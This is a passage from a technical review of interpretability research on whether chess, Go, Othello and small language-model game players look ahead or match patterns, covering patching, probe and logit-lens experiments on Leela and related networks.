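They tested this by blocking information from leaving the 3rd move's target square, but only in the heads for the piece that makes the 3rd move. In the example, that would mean setting to zero the weights through which other squares receive information from h4 in the 29 rook heads. They left intact each head's connection back to the piece's source square, which is d4 in the example. The network could then still represent the rook's move to h4 but would have trouble computing what the rook does there, such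 as giving check along the h-file. They measured the effect only on puzzles whose principal variation continues after the 3rd move, so that there were further consequences to work out. This excludes the example, which ends in checkmate at the 3rd move.

In 60% of these puzzles, the log-odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the same square in the heads for other pieces, or a random square in the heads for the right piece, had little effect.

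The comparison with other pieces is useful because it holds the square constant. If h4 mattered only because something there was under attack, it should make little difference whether the information left through rook heads or bishop heads. The result fits a network that computes what a rook would do on h4, but it also fits a simpler feature that marks the squares a rook could reach in two steps. Jenner and colleagues say that these heads probably have many functions unrelated to look-ahead, and their experiment disables every function that depends on information from h4.

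This intervention has a large effect in far more puzzles than the one on L12H12, but it also removes many more connections, so the two percentages do not measure the relative importance of the heads.

### Reading the 3rd move with a probe

Since patching and ablation could not identify the move, Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to name it. They modelled it on L12H12, which compares activations at two squares to decide how strongly to connect them. Because it works with pairs of squares in this way, it is called a bilinear probe. Its formula is

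P(t₃ = y | t₁) = softmax_y (h_yᵀ Uᵀ V h_t₁ + c)

Here t₁ and t₃ are the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves, and h_y is the list of 768 activations at square y after a given layer. U and V are tables of learned weights, and c is a learned constant. In the example, the calculation goes as follows:

1. V turns the 768 activations at g6 into 32 numbers.
2. U turns the activations at each of the 64 squares into 32 numbers as well.
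3. For each square, the probe multiplies its 32 numbers by the corresponding numbers for g6, adds up the products and adds c. This gives the square a score.
4. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives 64 probabilities that add up to 1.

If the probe works, h4 gets the highest probability. A second probe, with the same form but its own weights, then starts from h4 and looks for the square the rook comes from:

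P(s₃ = y | t₃) = softmax_y (h_yᵀ U′ᵀ V′ h_t₃ + c′)

The researchers trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. The probes' accuracy in finding the 3rd move's target square mostly rose from layer to layer and peaked at 92% after layer 12. Probes on the copy of Leela with random weights reached 15%, and guessing among the 64 squares would give less than 2%.

Each of these probes has about 49,000 weights, compared with 160 for the Sokoban probes described earlier, and can compare any square on the board with g6. The probe might therefore do some chess reasoning itself, such as combining the position of an enemy king with the squares a rook can reach. The comparison with a random network does not fully rule this out, for the reason given earlier.

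The choice of puzzles also makes high accuracy possible. Each has an obvious reply and a single good 3rd move, and T82 finds that move when the position arises. An ordinary position with several sensible continuations might have no single 3rd move for the probe to predict.

Jenner told Filan that the probe result alone would be "very suggestive" but hard to interpret. The obvious next step is to edit the activations the probe reads and see whether the network changes its move. Jenner said that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often makes the network play worse, but that random changes of a similar kind worsen its play about as much. The researchers also had no edit that made the network choose a different, predictable move.

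The chess evidence does not meet the definition of a plan used by Taufeeque and colleagues, which requires that editing the represented plan change the agent's behaviour to match. Jenner and colleagues can make Leela miss the knight sacrifice by disturbing its activations at h4, but they have not made it play a different first move by replacing the third move it represents with another.

### Sacrifices and other kinds of line

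In the example, Black's reply captures the knight on the square it just moved to. The first move and the reply land on the same square in 83% of the filtered puzzles but only 47% of the original ones. Jenner and colleagues suggest that sacrifices are harder for the weak network, so choosing puzzles it fails to solve raises the share of sacrifices.

The imbalance matters because the effects are generally much stronger when the first two target squares are the same. In the about 3,800 puzzles where they differ, most of the results keep the same form but are weaker. L12H12 is an exception, because removing the connection from the 3rd move's target to the 1st move's target has less effect in these puzzles than removing the head's other 4,095 connections. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the head may have a different function there.

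When Black captures on g6, that square is the target of both the 1st and the 2nd move, so L12H12 might be sending information to the 2nd move's target rather than the 1st's. But in positions where the two targets differ, cutting the connection to the 2nd move's target has even less effect than cutting the connection to the 1st move's target.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, divides the puzzles more finely, using the same version of T82. Cruz labels each puzzle with one digit per move, which identifies the square where the move lands. The first square is 1, each new square gets the next digit, and a move to an earlier square repeats that square's digit. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle because the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands on a new square. Where necessary, Cruz adds an M for lines that contain checkmate or an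 N for those that don't, so the knight sacrifice is also an M112 puzzle.

The table gives Cruz's results for puzzles that are three moves long.

| Set | What happens | Effect of patching the 3rd move's target | Heads with a strong effect when patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | The reply lands where the 1st move did, usually capturing the piece, and the player continues elsewhere | Strongest | L12H12 above all |
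| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | Weaker | No single head |
| 122 | The player's second turn lands where the reply did, capturing the piece that has just moved | Weakest | No single head |
| 111 | All three moves land on one square | Not separable from the effect of the 1st move's target | L11H10 and L11H13 |

No single head matters much in sets 122 and 123, so the L12H12 result does not explain how the network chooses its move there. The network may still look ahead in those puzzles. If several heads carry the same information, patching one will have little effect because the others still supply it. In set 123, the 3rd move's target square still matters, so the network must get some information from that square by another route. Cruz notes that these methods can miss effects spread over many components.

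### The 5th and 7th moves

The 5th and 7th moves are the player's third and fourth turns, counting the current one. Cruz used Jenner and colleagues' puzzles to study the 5th move. Few of those puzzles continue to a 7th move, so Cruz collected another 2,200 under looser conditions. Little Demon 2 could assign the first move a probability of up to 20%, and the opponent's reply no longer had to be obvious.

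Patching the 5th move's target has some effect in most sets. The effect is large in set 11223, moderate in 11234 and barely visible in 11233. Cruz noticed that this matches the order found for the 3rd move. The last three digits of 11223 follow the same pattern as 112, with two moves on one square and the next on a new one. The last three of 11234 correspond to 123, and those of 11233 to 122. The effect seems to depend on how a move relates to the two before it rather than on how far ahead it is.

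L12H12 shows a similar regularity. In set 11223, it carries information from the 5th move's target to the targets of the 1st and 3rd moves. When a line contains the 112 pattern twice, the later occurrence usually takes precedence, but Cruz reports exceptions. In set 12334, for instance, the head should mainly carry information from the 5th move under this rule, but it carries information from the 3rd.

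This is some of the better evidence that T82 has learned something more general than a list of two-turn tricks, because a head that performs the same function at different depths is useful in many combinations. But that function depends heavily on which pieces land on which squares, whereas a program that stepped through the moves one by one would treat 112 and 122 the same way.

The evidence is weak for the 7th move, which is close to the limit of what the methods can detect. Patching its target usually has a small effect, and the ordering of the sets holds only loosely. The probes lose accuracy with distance, and for the 7th move they do only slightly better on T82 than on a random network. Cruz concludes that the network can process information up to seven moves ahead, but describes the 7th as near the network's limit. Look-ahead is well supported for the 3rd move and, in many lines, for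 the 5th.

The attention head L12H17 has little effect in three-move puzzles, but in some five-move puzzles it carries information from the 3rd move's target square to the 1st move's, and Cruz detected almost no other effect. When such a line begins with a sacrifice and the 5th move returns to the square of the 1st, the network relies on L12H17 more than on L12H12. L13H3 does the same on a smaller scale. The roles of L11H10 and L11H13 are less clear, because patching them has an effect in some puzzle sets but cutting their connections between the important squares has very little.

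Of the two main heads, L12H12 matters more in lines that lead to checkmate, and L12H17 matters more in lines that don't. Since checkmate ends the game, a network could learn special features for it, such as squares from which a rook would attack a trapped king. Some of L12H12's importance in the original experiments may come from such features, but this doesn't show up in the average over all puzzles.

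### The missing reply

Patching gives little evidence that Leela uses the opponent's moves. Jenner and colleagues saw no large effect at the target square of the 2nd move when it differed from the target square of the 1st. Cruz found no set in which a separate target square for the 2nd or 4th move had a significant direct effect. A human player who calculates the knight sacrifice, by contrast, has to consider Black's reply, because the rook gives checkmate only after the pawn has left h7.

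The information does seem to be present. In set 12345, Cruz trained probes that found the target squares of both players' moves with high accuracy, which generally peaked at layer 13. The 4th move was harder to read than the 5th, which is odd if the network works through the line in order, since the 5th move often depends on the 4th.

Jenner and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effect of the 2nd move. First, the opponent's reply is usually obvious in their puzzles, which the filter was meant to ensure. Second, an intervention that hides the opponent's best reply need not make the player's first move look worse, just as a sacrifice is no less attractive to a player who has overlooked the best defence.

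A third possible explanation is that patching reveals only what differs between the two inputs. In the example, Black would still take the knight when there is a piece on h6, so the reply may be the same in both runs. Replacing its representation with an identical one would change nothing, however much the network relied on it. Testing the role of the reply would require altered positions in which Black answers the same first move differently. Until someone runs that test, the experiments support look-ahead to the player's own next turn better than a step-by-step simulation of both sides.

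### Solved puzzles and ordinary positions

All of the main experiments use puzzles that T82 solves. Jenner and colleagues explain that their methods search for one specific line, which is the correct continuation when the network succeeds, but could be any of many wrong ones when it fails. Without failed puzzles, their data cannot show whether look-ahead makes the difference between success and failure. Sandmann and colleagues later repeated the three tests on puzzles that Leela gets wrong and found similar patterns with somewhat smaller causal effects (discussed in a later section).

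The effects vary even among the selected puzzles. Jenner told Filan that they tend to be large where they occur but that some puzzles show none. The researchers examined several of those puzzles by hand and could usually find a reason, although Jenner added that "maybe that shouldn't convince readers". Failed results are easy to explain afterward, and the paper does not derive a rule from these explanations for predicting which puzzles should show the effect.

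There is much less evidence of look-ahead outside the puzzles. In a comment on the post by Jenner and colleagues, Jenner writes that the mechanisms seem much less common in random positions, though this is an informal observation. Jenner adds that much of Leela's strength comes from making good decisions in normal positions, where small advantages add up over a game. The experiments therefore do not measure how much weaker Leela would be without look-ahead.

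Jenner guesses that some look-ahead always takes place, because a neural network can't easily switch off part of its computation completely. In quiet positions, heuristics might be enough to determine the move, so removing the look-ahead would not change the output. This is plausible, but researchers cannot distinguish look-ahead that has no influence from absent look-ahead by intervening and checking whether the chosen move changes. A probe might help if they could first establish which continuation the network should represent.

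The network's algorithm is also unknown. Jenner described two possibilities to Filan. The network might start from an attractive future move, such as the rook's checkmate on h4, and look for a first move that prepares it. Or it might consider several first moves, work out a good continuation for each, and use those to judge the first moves. Both would make h4 important and require information to travel from there to g6. Only the second would involve comparing lines of play, which these experiments were not designed to test for.

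## Whether board-game networks compare lines or match patterns

Jenner and colleagues followed a single line in each puzzle, so their results don't show whether T82 also compares alternative lines, as search requires. Cruz tested this in positions where the network does not clearly favor one of two moves over the other.

### Two lines in one position

Cruz needed puzzles with two clear lines, A and B, each three moves long. T82 had to give each of the two first moves a probability of at least 30%. After either one, it had to give at least 70% to the opponent's reply and then to the player's next move. One line had to be the principal variation, and it could not end in checkmate. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares, so that patching one square would not disturb two moves at once. Only 609 of about 4 million Lichess puzzles met all the conditions.

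In the altered positions, both first moves had to be worse but still legal. Patching the square where line B's first move lands consistently raised the odds of line A's first move, and vice versa. This is unsurprising, because the network computes a move's score partly from its target square. But patching the target square of line B's *third* move often had the same effect. Cruz concludes that the network considers several sequences of moves.

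The rise in A's odds is weaker evidence of comparison than it seems. Suppose only two moves matter, and the network gives them raw scores a and b. It converts these into probabilities, with p_A = e^a / (e^a + e^b), and so

ln(p_A / (1 − p_A)) = a − b

If a patch lowers b by 0.5, the log-odds of A rise by 0.5, which raises A's probability from 50% to 62%. This happens even if the patch doesn't change the network's evaluation of A, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The experiment therefore shows that the 3rd-move square in each line supports that line's first move.

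That is still more than look-ahead along one line. If the network scores two first moves by what follows each of them and plays the one with the higher score, it comes close to search as Taufeeque and colleagues define it. But two pattern detectors would produce the same measurements without evaluating where either line leads, if each recognized one tactic and raised the score of its first move. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

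An even split between two moves also doesn't mean that the network has weighed them and found them equal. As Miłosz and colleagues point out, Leela was trained to predict the visits of recorded searches, not an engine's value for each move. The network may split its probability because searches divided their visits in similar positions.

L12H12 seems to handle the two lines independently. It moves information from the third move to the first within each line, and little information passes between the lines. It also tends to do this for the principal variation when T82's top move is a different one, so the network processes some lines that it does not end up choosing.

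Cruz found an exception in a few hand-made puzzles with two different ways to force checkmate. In these puzzles, the head also linked the third move of one line to the first move of the other. Cruz suggests that this reflects a sophisticated evaluation of several winning lines. A simpler possibility is that the head picks out promising squares around the king without representing which line they belong to. The network did not always choose a checkmate in these puzzles, even though some were relatively simple.

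### A test with composed problems

One critic of the look-ahead result argued in an online post that Leela has learned "multi-move patterns", which cover both where the pieces stand and which squares they will be able to reach later. On this view, an algorithm should generalize to unusual positions after relatively little training, whereas a network that relies on patterns must be trained on many versions of each pattern.

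The critic's test used the network's second output, its estimate of who will win. If Leela plays the first move of a forced checkmate because it has found the checkmate, it should also give itself a high chance of winning, whereas that estimate could stay low if it has only recognized a promising move.

The critic collected 193,704 problems from a German association of chess composers, whose solutions are meant to be hard to guess. Removing problems with unusual rules or faulty solutions, and then those with more than one winning move, left 1,895. In 1,274 of these, White could force checkmate in fewer than ten turns.

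Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the 1,895 problems. It estimated White's chance of winning at about 40% on average in the problems it solved, however long the checkmate took, and about 30% in those it missed. When White had far fewer pieces than Black, the estimate fell to nearly zero, even in problems where Leela had found the winning move. Leela also solved longer checkmates more often than shorter ones, the opposite of what we would expect from a player who calculates.

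The critic conceded that a mix of pattern recognition and occasional look-ahead could explain the data, but thought the data ruled out deliberate calculation as a substantial part of Leela's strength.

Jenner replied that the problems were probably too hard, and that Leela might often get the first move right because it looked natural, without identifying why it worked. Filtering the puzzles with a weaker network was meant to exclude such cases. The critic had considered a similar filter, but expected people to object that it selected puzzles that transformers are bad at.

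This reply explains the low estimates, but it requires accepting that Leela often finds the right move in hard problems without detecting the win. In the filtered puzzles, by contrast, Jenner and colleagues lowered both outputs by patching the 3rd move's target square. Both sets of results can hold if Leela uses look-ahead for some tactics but not others.

Jenner also thought it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength, and objected mainly to the words "ruled out". By the end of the exchange, Jenner could not name an experiment whose result the two of them would clearly predict differently.

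### Longer lines

The finding that Leela solves longer checkmates more often does not hold for puzzles from human games. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports that the newer network BT4, again without search, solved 99.6% of Lichess checkmate puzzles in one turn, 97.0% in two, 89.0% in three, 77.6% in four and 70.7% in five.

These figures do not refute the earlier ones, because the networks and the puzzles both differ. The critic suggested that composers give short problems more surprising first moves, which could hide any effect of length. A decline with length is also weak evidence of calculation, because pattern matching could produce it too. A long combination has more conditions that a pattern must capture, and any particular long combination is rarer in the training games.

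A more direct test is whether longer lines use more of the network's layers. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026) studied Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players. One of its inputs is a rating, so a researcher can make it play like a beginner or a strong amateur without changing any weights. Litman disabled each of its 128 attention heads in turn, measured the change in a move's raw score, and computed the average layer of the heads that mattered, weighted by their effects.

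Raising the rating from 700 to 2500 moved this average deeper for every kind of move Litman tested. The shift was 0.88 layers for knight forks that attack the king and queen. For other tactics, Litman used 350 puzzles of each kind and subtracted the shift for the best alternative move in the same position. The remaining shift was 0.15 layers for checkmate in one turn, 0.10 for checkmate in two and 0.12 for checkmate in three, with overlapping margins of error. It differed more clearly by kind of tactic, from almost nothing for sacrifices to 0.30 layers for checkmates by a knight against a hemmed-in king.

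As the rating changes, Maia-3's computation shifts no more for longer checkmates than for shorter ones. We might expect a larger shift for longer ones if the network stepped through a line one move at a time and went further at higher ratings. But Litman's figures measure how the computation shifts with rating, not how many layers a given line takes. Maia-3 also learned from human moves, whereas Leela learned from search, so Leela could work differently.

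### Separate pathways for separate moves

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* presents a way to follow the computation behind each candidate move in BT4. Individual activations in the network are hard to interpret because each takes part in many computations. The researchers therefore trained stand-ins for both parts of every layer, the attention heads and the part that processes each square separately. Each stand-in computes nearly the same output as the original part using 16,384 units called features, only 30 of which are active on any square.

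Many features have a recognizable meaning. One is active wherever the player has a pawn, and another where an enemy rook guards a square along its row. The stand-ins account for more than 60% of the variation in the original outputs in every layer, but this can still leave a good deal unexplained.

To trace a move, the researchers follow these steps:

1. Remove each active feature in turn and record how much the move's probability changes.
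2. Keep the features with the largest effects.
3. Connect two of them if removing the earlier one changes the later one by more than a tenth.

The result is a network of causes for that move, which they call a reasoning pathway.

The researchers compared the pathways for BT4's two most probable moves in many positions, using the 100 most influential features for each. On average, the two sets had about 13 features in common, or 7.05% of the distinct features across both. That percentage fell to 1.63% in positions where the network strongly preferred one move, and rose to 8.39% where the top two were close. In the positions with a strong preference, removing a feature changed later features in its own pathway by 67.1% on average, but those in the other pathway by only 1.8%.

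The researchers describe this as parallel reasoning about candidate moves, which fits Cruz's observation that L12H12 treats two lines independently. But each pathway belongs to a first move, not to a line of play, and the network's design makes this separation more likely because BT4, like T82, scores a move from the activations at its source and target squares. As expected from this design, the overlap rises to 13.7% when the top two moves share a source square. A collection of rules, each supporting a different move, would also produce separate pathways.

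Some individual pathways do contain future moves. BT4 finds the knight sacrifice on g6 described earlier, and its pathway includes features for a rook attack on h4 that feed into g6 in the last layers. This supports the T82 result with a different network and method. The pathway also includes a feature for the black pawn's guard of g6, which the T82 experiments had not shown to matter. This feature carries information about the opponent's possible reply, but it need not represent the capture as a future event, because the pawn already guards g6 in the current position.

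In the most detailed case, BT4 misses a checkmate. White can mate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, but BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%, below the 35.8% it gives a pawn capture. The researchers found features through which a white bishop's control of h7 supports the queen move, and suppressing them reduced the move's probability to 0.7%. They also copied the feature for an enemy rook's guard onto h7, as if a rook defended the pawn there, and the probability fell to 9.3%. Both edits changed the probability in the direction that the features' meanings predict.

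The reason for the failure is harder to reconcile with search. When the researchers removed a white pawn on g2 that has nothing to do with the checkmate, the probability of the queen move rose to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board but disabling the feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6%. The researchers trace the effect to features for the safety of White's queen and king, which favoured a more cautious move.

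A procedure that examined the position after each candidate move would choose checkmate regardless of any pawn. Here the network seems to add up considerations for and against each move and get the total wrong. This is only one position, chosen because the network was undecided, and BT4 solves nearly all checkmates in one. Still, it shows that the network can recognize the parts of a winning move without treating the win as decisive. The next section covers a related failure that Sandmann and colleagues studied, in which heuristics override look-ahead.

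### How far rules of thumb can go

*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, an online essay, proposes that networks handle new situations by combining simple learned heuristics in new ways, with later layers using the outputs of earlier ones. This does not rule out search, since a search could consist of such heuristics. This section concerns the narrower claim that the heuristics never form a general procedure for comparing lines.

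The best-studied example comes from Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and turn over enemy discs that they enclose in a straight line. Researchers trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters, on sequences of random legal moves, solely to predict which moves are legal next. Linear probes can recover the state of every square from its activations. When researchers edit the activations to change the board that the probes decode, the model's predicted moves change to match the new board.

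In 2024, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* examined how the network computes the board and the legal moves, and found many separate rules tied to particular squares. One rule is roughly that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the error.

Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make some move legal. Researchers looked for individual neurons that detect small groups of these patterns. In three of the later layers, neurons that each support a single move covered 75.2% of the patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. Disabling such neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by a modest 1.5 percentage points on average and hardly affected other squares.

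The researchers could not rule out that the network also has a compact algorithm, and they noted that the network may be much larger than its task needs, which leaves room for memorized rules. Othello-GPT is also not trained to win, so its task gives it no reason to look ahead. But it illustrates how a network can accurately represent and use information that it computed with a patchwork of local rules. So even a successful edit to Leela's representation of a future move would not show that Leela found the move by searching.

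Most of the results on T82 have a similar explanation. The network might recognize the whole knight sacrifice as one pattern: a knight can give check on g6, only the h-pawn can take it, and a rook can reach h4. This rule depends on h4, so patching h4 breaks it. The network computes the knight move's score at g6, so a head must carry the information there. The rule does not need to represent the opponent's reply as a separate event, which would explain why patching the reply had so little effect. Different tactics would have different rules, which would explain why Cruz's results varied so much between kinds of puzzle.

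L12H12 performs the same function at different depths, which does not fit the idea that the network stores a list of complete tactics. The network could instead combine smaller rules. One might detect that a rook on h4 would give checkmate, and another might use this to favour the knight move. But the first rule already represents a future move, so this heuristic account includes look-ahead. It still differs from a search account on whether the network evaluates and compares the lines it represents.

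Another difficulty, raised in a comment on the Othello analysis, is that fast parallel computation can look like a bag of heuristics even when it carries out an exact algorithm. For example, a circuit can add two numbers in a fixed number of steps using many simple logical operations, and no single part of it looks like the method taught at school. Similarly, a program that checks every square in a loop becomes many separate local checks if they all run at once. The commenter suggests asking whether a short description could generate all the rules, in which case the network may have learned an algorithm.

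### Ladders in Go

Go offers an earlier test with much longer sequences. Players place stones on the points of a 19 × 19 grid and capture a group by filling every empty point next to it. In a *ladder*, each of the attacker's moves leaves the group with only one adjacent empty point. The defender extends the group by one stone, the attacker blocks it again, and the two lines of stones zigzag across the board until the group reaches the edge and is captured. If the defender already has a stone in the ladder's path, called a ladder breaker, the group usually escapes. A human player reads a ladder by following this forced sequence, which can last for dozens of moves.

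Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, studied Leela Zero, an open-source copy of AlphaGo Zero, with its search turned off. Its convolutional network has 40 blocks of layers with 256 channels each. Du made 50 pairs of positions that differed only in whether they contained a ladder breaker. The network gave the move that continues the ladder a typical probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one.

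Du then ran the network on the boards without a breaker and patched in activations from the boards with one. Replacing channel 118 alone in the first five blocks produced 79.9% of the breaker's effect. The next most important channel produced 15.7%. Later processing is spread widely over the network, but most of the information about the breaker first passes through channel 118.

The speed of the judgement is more relevant to whether the network searches. Information in this network can travel at most two points per block in any direction. In Du's example, the breaker is so far away that it cannot affect the ladder move until at least four blocks have run, and channel 118 registers it almost as soon as it can. Playing the ladder out that far would take roughly a dozen stones from each side, so the network appears to judge the ladder from the geometry of the board instead.

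Du found another sign of this by moving one stone so that there was no ladder. The network no longer favored the ladder move, but channel 118 hardly changed. The channel seems to detect a stone in a certain direction, and other parts of the network determine whether a ladder makes it relevant. The network also has separate mechanisms for the four directions a ladder can run, and it is less accurate on ladders whose starting section is unusually short or long. Du attributes the errors on the long ones to their rarity in real games, because players seldom play ladders out.

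Du's result shows that a network can judge the end of a long forced sequence without representing the moves in between, so correct answers about distant outcomes are poor evidence that a network looks far ahead. It doesn't show that Leela's chess network uses shortcuts. This shortcut suits ladders in Go, which follow the same path every time, and most chess combinations have no such fixed path.

Such shortcuts can fail even in very strong programs. An expert Go player commented on Du's post that Leela Zero sometimes fails to detect when a large group is one move from capture, and concluded that such networks learn "heuristics on top of heuristics". Researchers have also beaten KataGo, a stronger Go program, by building a large circular group whose danger the program misses.

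### Unfamiliar positions

Leela's critic proposed that generalization distinguishes an algorithm from pattern matching. If so, researchers can look for an algorithm by withholding certain positions from training and testing the network on them. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) did this in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, using a 270-million-parameter network trained to imitate Stockfish's choice of move. They removed from the training data every position that can arise only after a pawn has promoted, such as one with three white queens or two white bishops on squares of the same colour.

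On 1,000 puzzles with such positions, the network chose Stockfish's top move 67.7% of the time, against 70.5% on ordinary puzzles. It found the complete solution to 54.7% of these puzzles and 58.8% of the ordinary ones. The small drop is evidence against memorization of whole positions. It is weaker evidence about whether the network searches, because a third queen in one corner may not affect a familiar tactic in another.

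Larger changes hurt the network's play more. In positions with up to 15 white knights and four rooks, 90.2% of its moves were still legal, but only 13.8% were among Stockfish's ten best. The second figure may understate the quality of its play, since White may have many more than ten good moves with so many pieces.

The researchers also tried Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns but keeps nearly all the other rules. The network adapted to some extent but was weaker than programs that search. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a steeper fall for DeepMind's similar network, from a rating of 2750 in standard chess to nearer amateur level. A player that calculates by a general method should keep its tactical skill when the pieces start elsewhere, but a lower rating does not show that this skill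 was lost, because ratings also depend on judging quiet opening positions, where learned patterns matter most.

### Language models on small boards

Unlike these networks, language models can write out lines of play before choosing a move. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three small language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, to play tic-tac-toe. The game has only 5,478 possible states, so the researchers could calculate the best move in each one.

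Training raised the share of best moves to between 27% and 76%, depending on the model and setup. Untrained models reached at most 8% when they had to use the same answer format. But the strongest model's accuracy dropped from 73% to 44% when it received the board as a text drawing instead of a description in words. The models also chose matching moves on rotated or reflected boards only a little more than half the time. This rate was the same whether or not those boards had appeared in training, which suggests inconsistency more than simple memorization.

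Inside the strongest model, training mostly made features of the prompt more prominent. In a middle layer, a statistic for how clearly the activations separate early, middle and late positions rose from 274 to 2,330. The same statistic for the strategic situation, such as having to block the opponent, rose only from 82 to 194. Probes decoded the strategic situation no more accurately after training than before, so training had not added information about it. Nagar and Tan conclude that the models learned to make better use of what the prompt already contains.

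Nagar and Tan took 100 pairs of similar boards with different best moves and patched the model by replacing its activations in layer 25 of 28 on one board with those from the other. The model switched to the other board's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without patching and 12 when the replacement came from an unrelated board. This locates the choice late in the network but does not explain how the model arrived at it. Nagar and Tan also read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote its reasoning, so they would have missed any strategy it worked out in the text.

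In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 9,696 passages of written reasoning from 14 language models playing four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board. Another model, GPT-5, converted each passage into a tree of the moves discussed in it. The trees had an average depth of 1.78 moves, whereas an earlier study estimated a depth of four to six moves for people playing the same game.

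Chen and colleagues then tried to predict each chosen move from its tree. One formula passed values back from the ends of the lines, assuming that both sides play their best moves. The other scored only the board immediately after each candidate move. The second formula predicted the choices better for every model they fitted. When the two formulas disagreed, only the second was correct on 1,236 turns, and only the first on 512. Removing passages from the written reasoning also suggested that the models relied mostly on the shallow moves.

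These models list and compare alternatives, but they make little use of the deeper lines they write down. T82 shows roughly the reverse, since the evidence that it uses the player's next turn is stronger than the evidence that it compares lines. The models in this tournament date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones, which are much stronger.

### Observations that would separate the two readings

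The table lists observations that would help show whether a chess network compares lines or matches patterns, and how far researchers have got with each.

| Observation | If the network compares lines | If it matches patterns | So far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change what a line wins, such as a queen instead of a knight, and keep the moves the same | The first move's score follows the size of the gain | The score changes mainly when a familiar pattern appears or breaks | None of these studies tried it |
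| Replace the opponent's represented reply with a different one | The later moves and the first move's score change to fit | There is little effect, or the play just gets worse | None of these studies tried it; the edit to the rook's guard in BT4 is a simpler version in one position |
| Look for lines that the network rejects | It represents each line together with a value | Several patterns are active, with no value for where each line leads | Cruz found traces of rejected lines but no such values |
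| Withhold one tactic from training | The network finds it from the rules of movement | The network misses it until it has seen examples | Mészáros and colleagues withheld kinds of position, not tactics |
| Compare short and long lines | Longer lines may need more layers | Depth depends on the kind of pattern | Litman found that the kind of tactic mattered more, but only in Maia-3 |

The first experiment would be most useful on Cruz's two-line puzzles. A researcher could make line B win more, leave line A unchanged, and record both raw scores before the network converts them to probabilities. If B's score rose in step with the gain across many different tactics, the network would be evaluating where the line leads. If A's score also fell, the network would be comparing the lines internally, not only in the final conversion to probabilities.

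Withholding a tactic would require training a new network, which takes a lot of compute. Leela's critic suggested a test that needs less: briefly retraining the existing network on helpmates, puzzles in which both sides cooperate to reach checkmate. Patterns learned from hostile opponents should help little with these puzzles, while a general ability to look ahead should carry over. Jenner expected Leela to learn helpmates faster than a new network would, but mostly because of knowledge closer to pattern recognition than to search. Fast learning alone would therefore not settle the question, and researchers would still need to look inside the retrained network to see what it had reused.

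## When the network finds the right move and plays another

Even if T82 represents future moves, the rest of the network may outweigh them when it chooses a move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tracked the network's preferred move from layer to layer and found that the network often reaches a puzzle's solution in one layer and drops it in a later one. They posted the paper in August 2025 and by late 2026 had expanded it into *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, which traces the failure to a preference for cautious play.

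### Reading a move from every layer

Sandmann and colleagues used a method called the *logit lens*. A logit is a raw score, before the network converts it into a probability. To apply the logit lens, a researcher takes the transformer's running total of layer outputs after an earlier layer, skips the remaining layers, and feeds the total to the last part of the network, which produces the logits.

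In many language models the total remains a plain sum until the end. Leela rescales it after every addition:

h′ = LayerNorm(α · h + u)

Here h is the total so far at one square, u is the new contribution and α is a constant of about 2.34. LayerNorm gives the 768 numbers a standard average and spread, multiplies each by a learned scale and adds a learned constant. This happens twice per layer, so the numbers are rescaled 30 times before they reach the last part of the network. To read an earlier layer, Sandmann and colleagues set u to zero in all later layers but keep the rescaling. They also remove the later layers' learned constants, although keeping them changes the share of puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

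This readout needs no training. Other researchers train a decoder for each layer to reproduce the network's final output, which would hide the differences between earlier layers and that output.

These readouts were the weakened versions of T82 in the tournament mentioned earlier. Sandmann and colleagues number the layers from 0, so layer 14 is the last.

| Move read after | Rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
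| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 8 | 1030 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (the full network) | 2268 |

The rating rises by only 124 points between layers 5 and 11, then by 1,151 over the last three layers. The middle layers can affect the network's choice without raising the rating much. In layer 10, the target square of the 3rd move already matters to that choice, but the readout scores a move only from its own source and target squares. It cannot use information on h4 to score a knight move to g6 until an attention head has copied that information to g6. L12H12 does this in layer 12, where the steep rise begins, so the copying may help explain the rise, although layer 12 also contains 23 other heads.

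The network also changes its ranking of the moves very late. In 10,000 positions from games between chess programs, the early layers' ranking is negatively correlated with the final ranking, and the correlation stays low until about layer 12. In the GPT-2 language models that Sandmann and colleagues used for comparison, agreement with the final ranking grows almost steadily from layer to layer.

### Forgotten puzzles

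In one puzzle, Black can force checkmate by capturing on f1 with the queen. This move ranks first after every layer from 0 to 13, and its probability reaches 88% after layer 12. It then falls to 31% after layer 13 and to 5.8% in the final output. The network's top move is instead a queen retreat to c8, with a probability of 37%, which Stockfish evaluates as losing for Black by the equivalent of almost five pawns.

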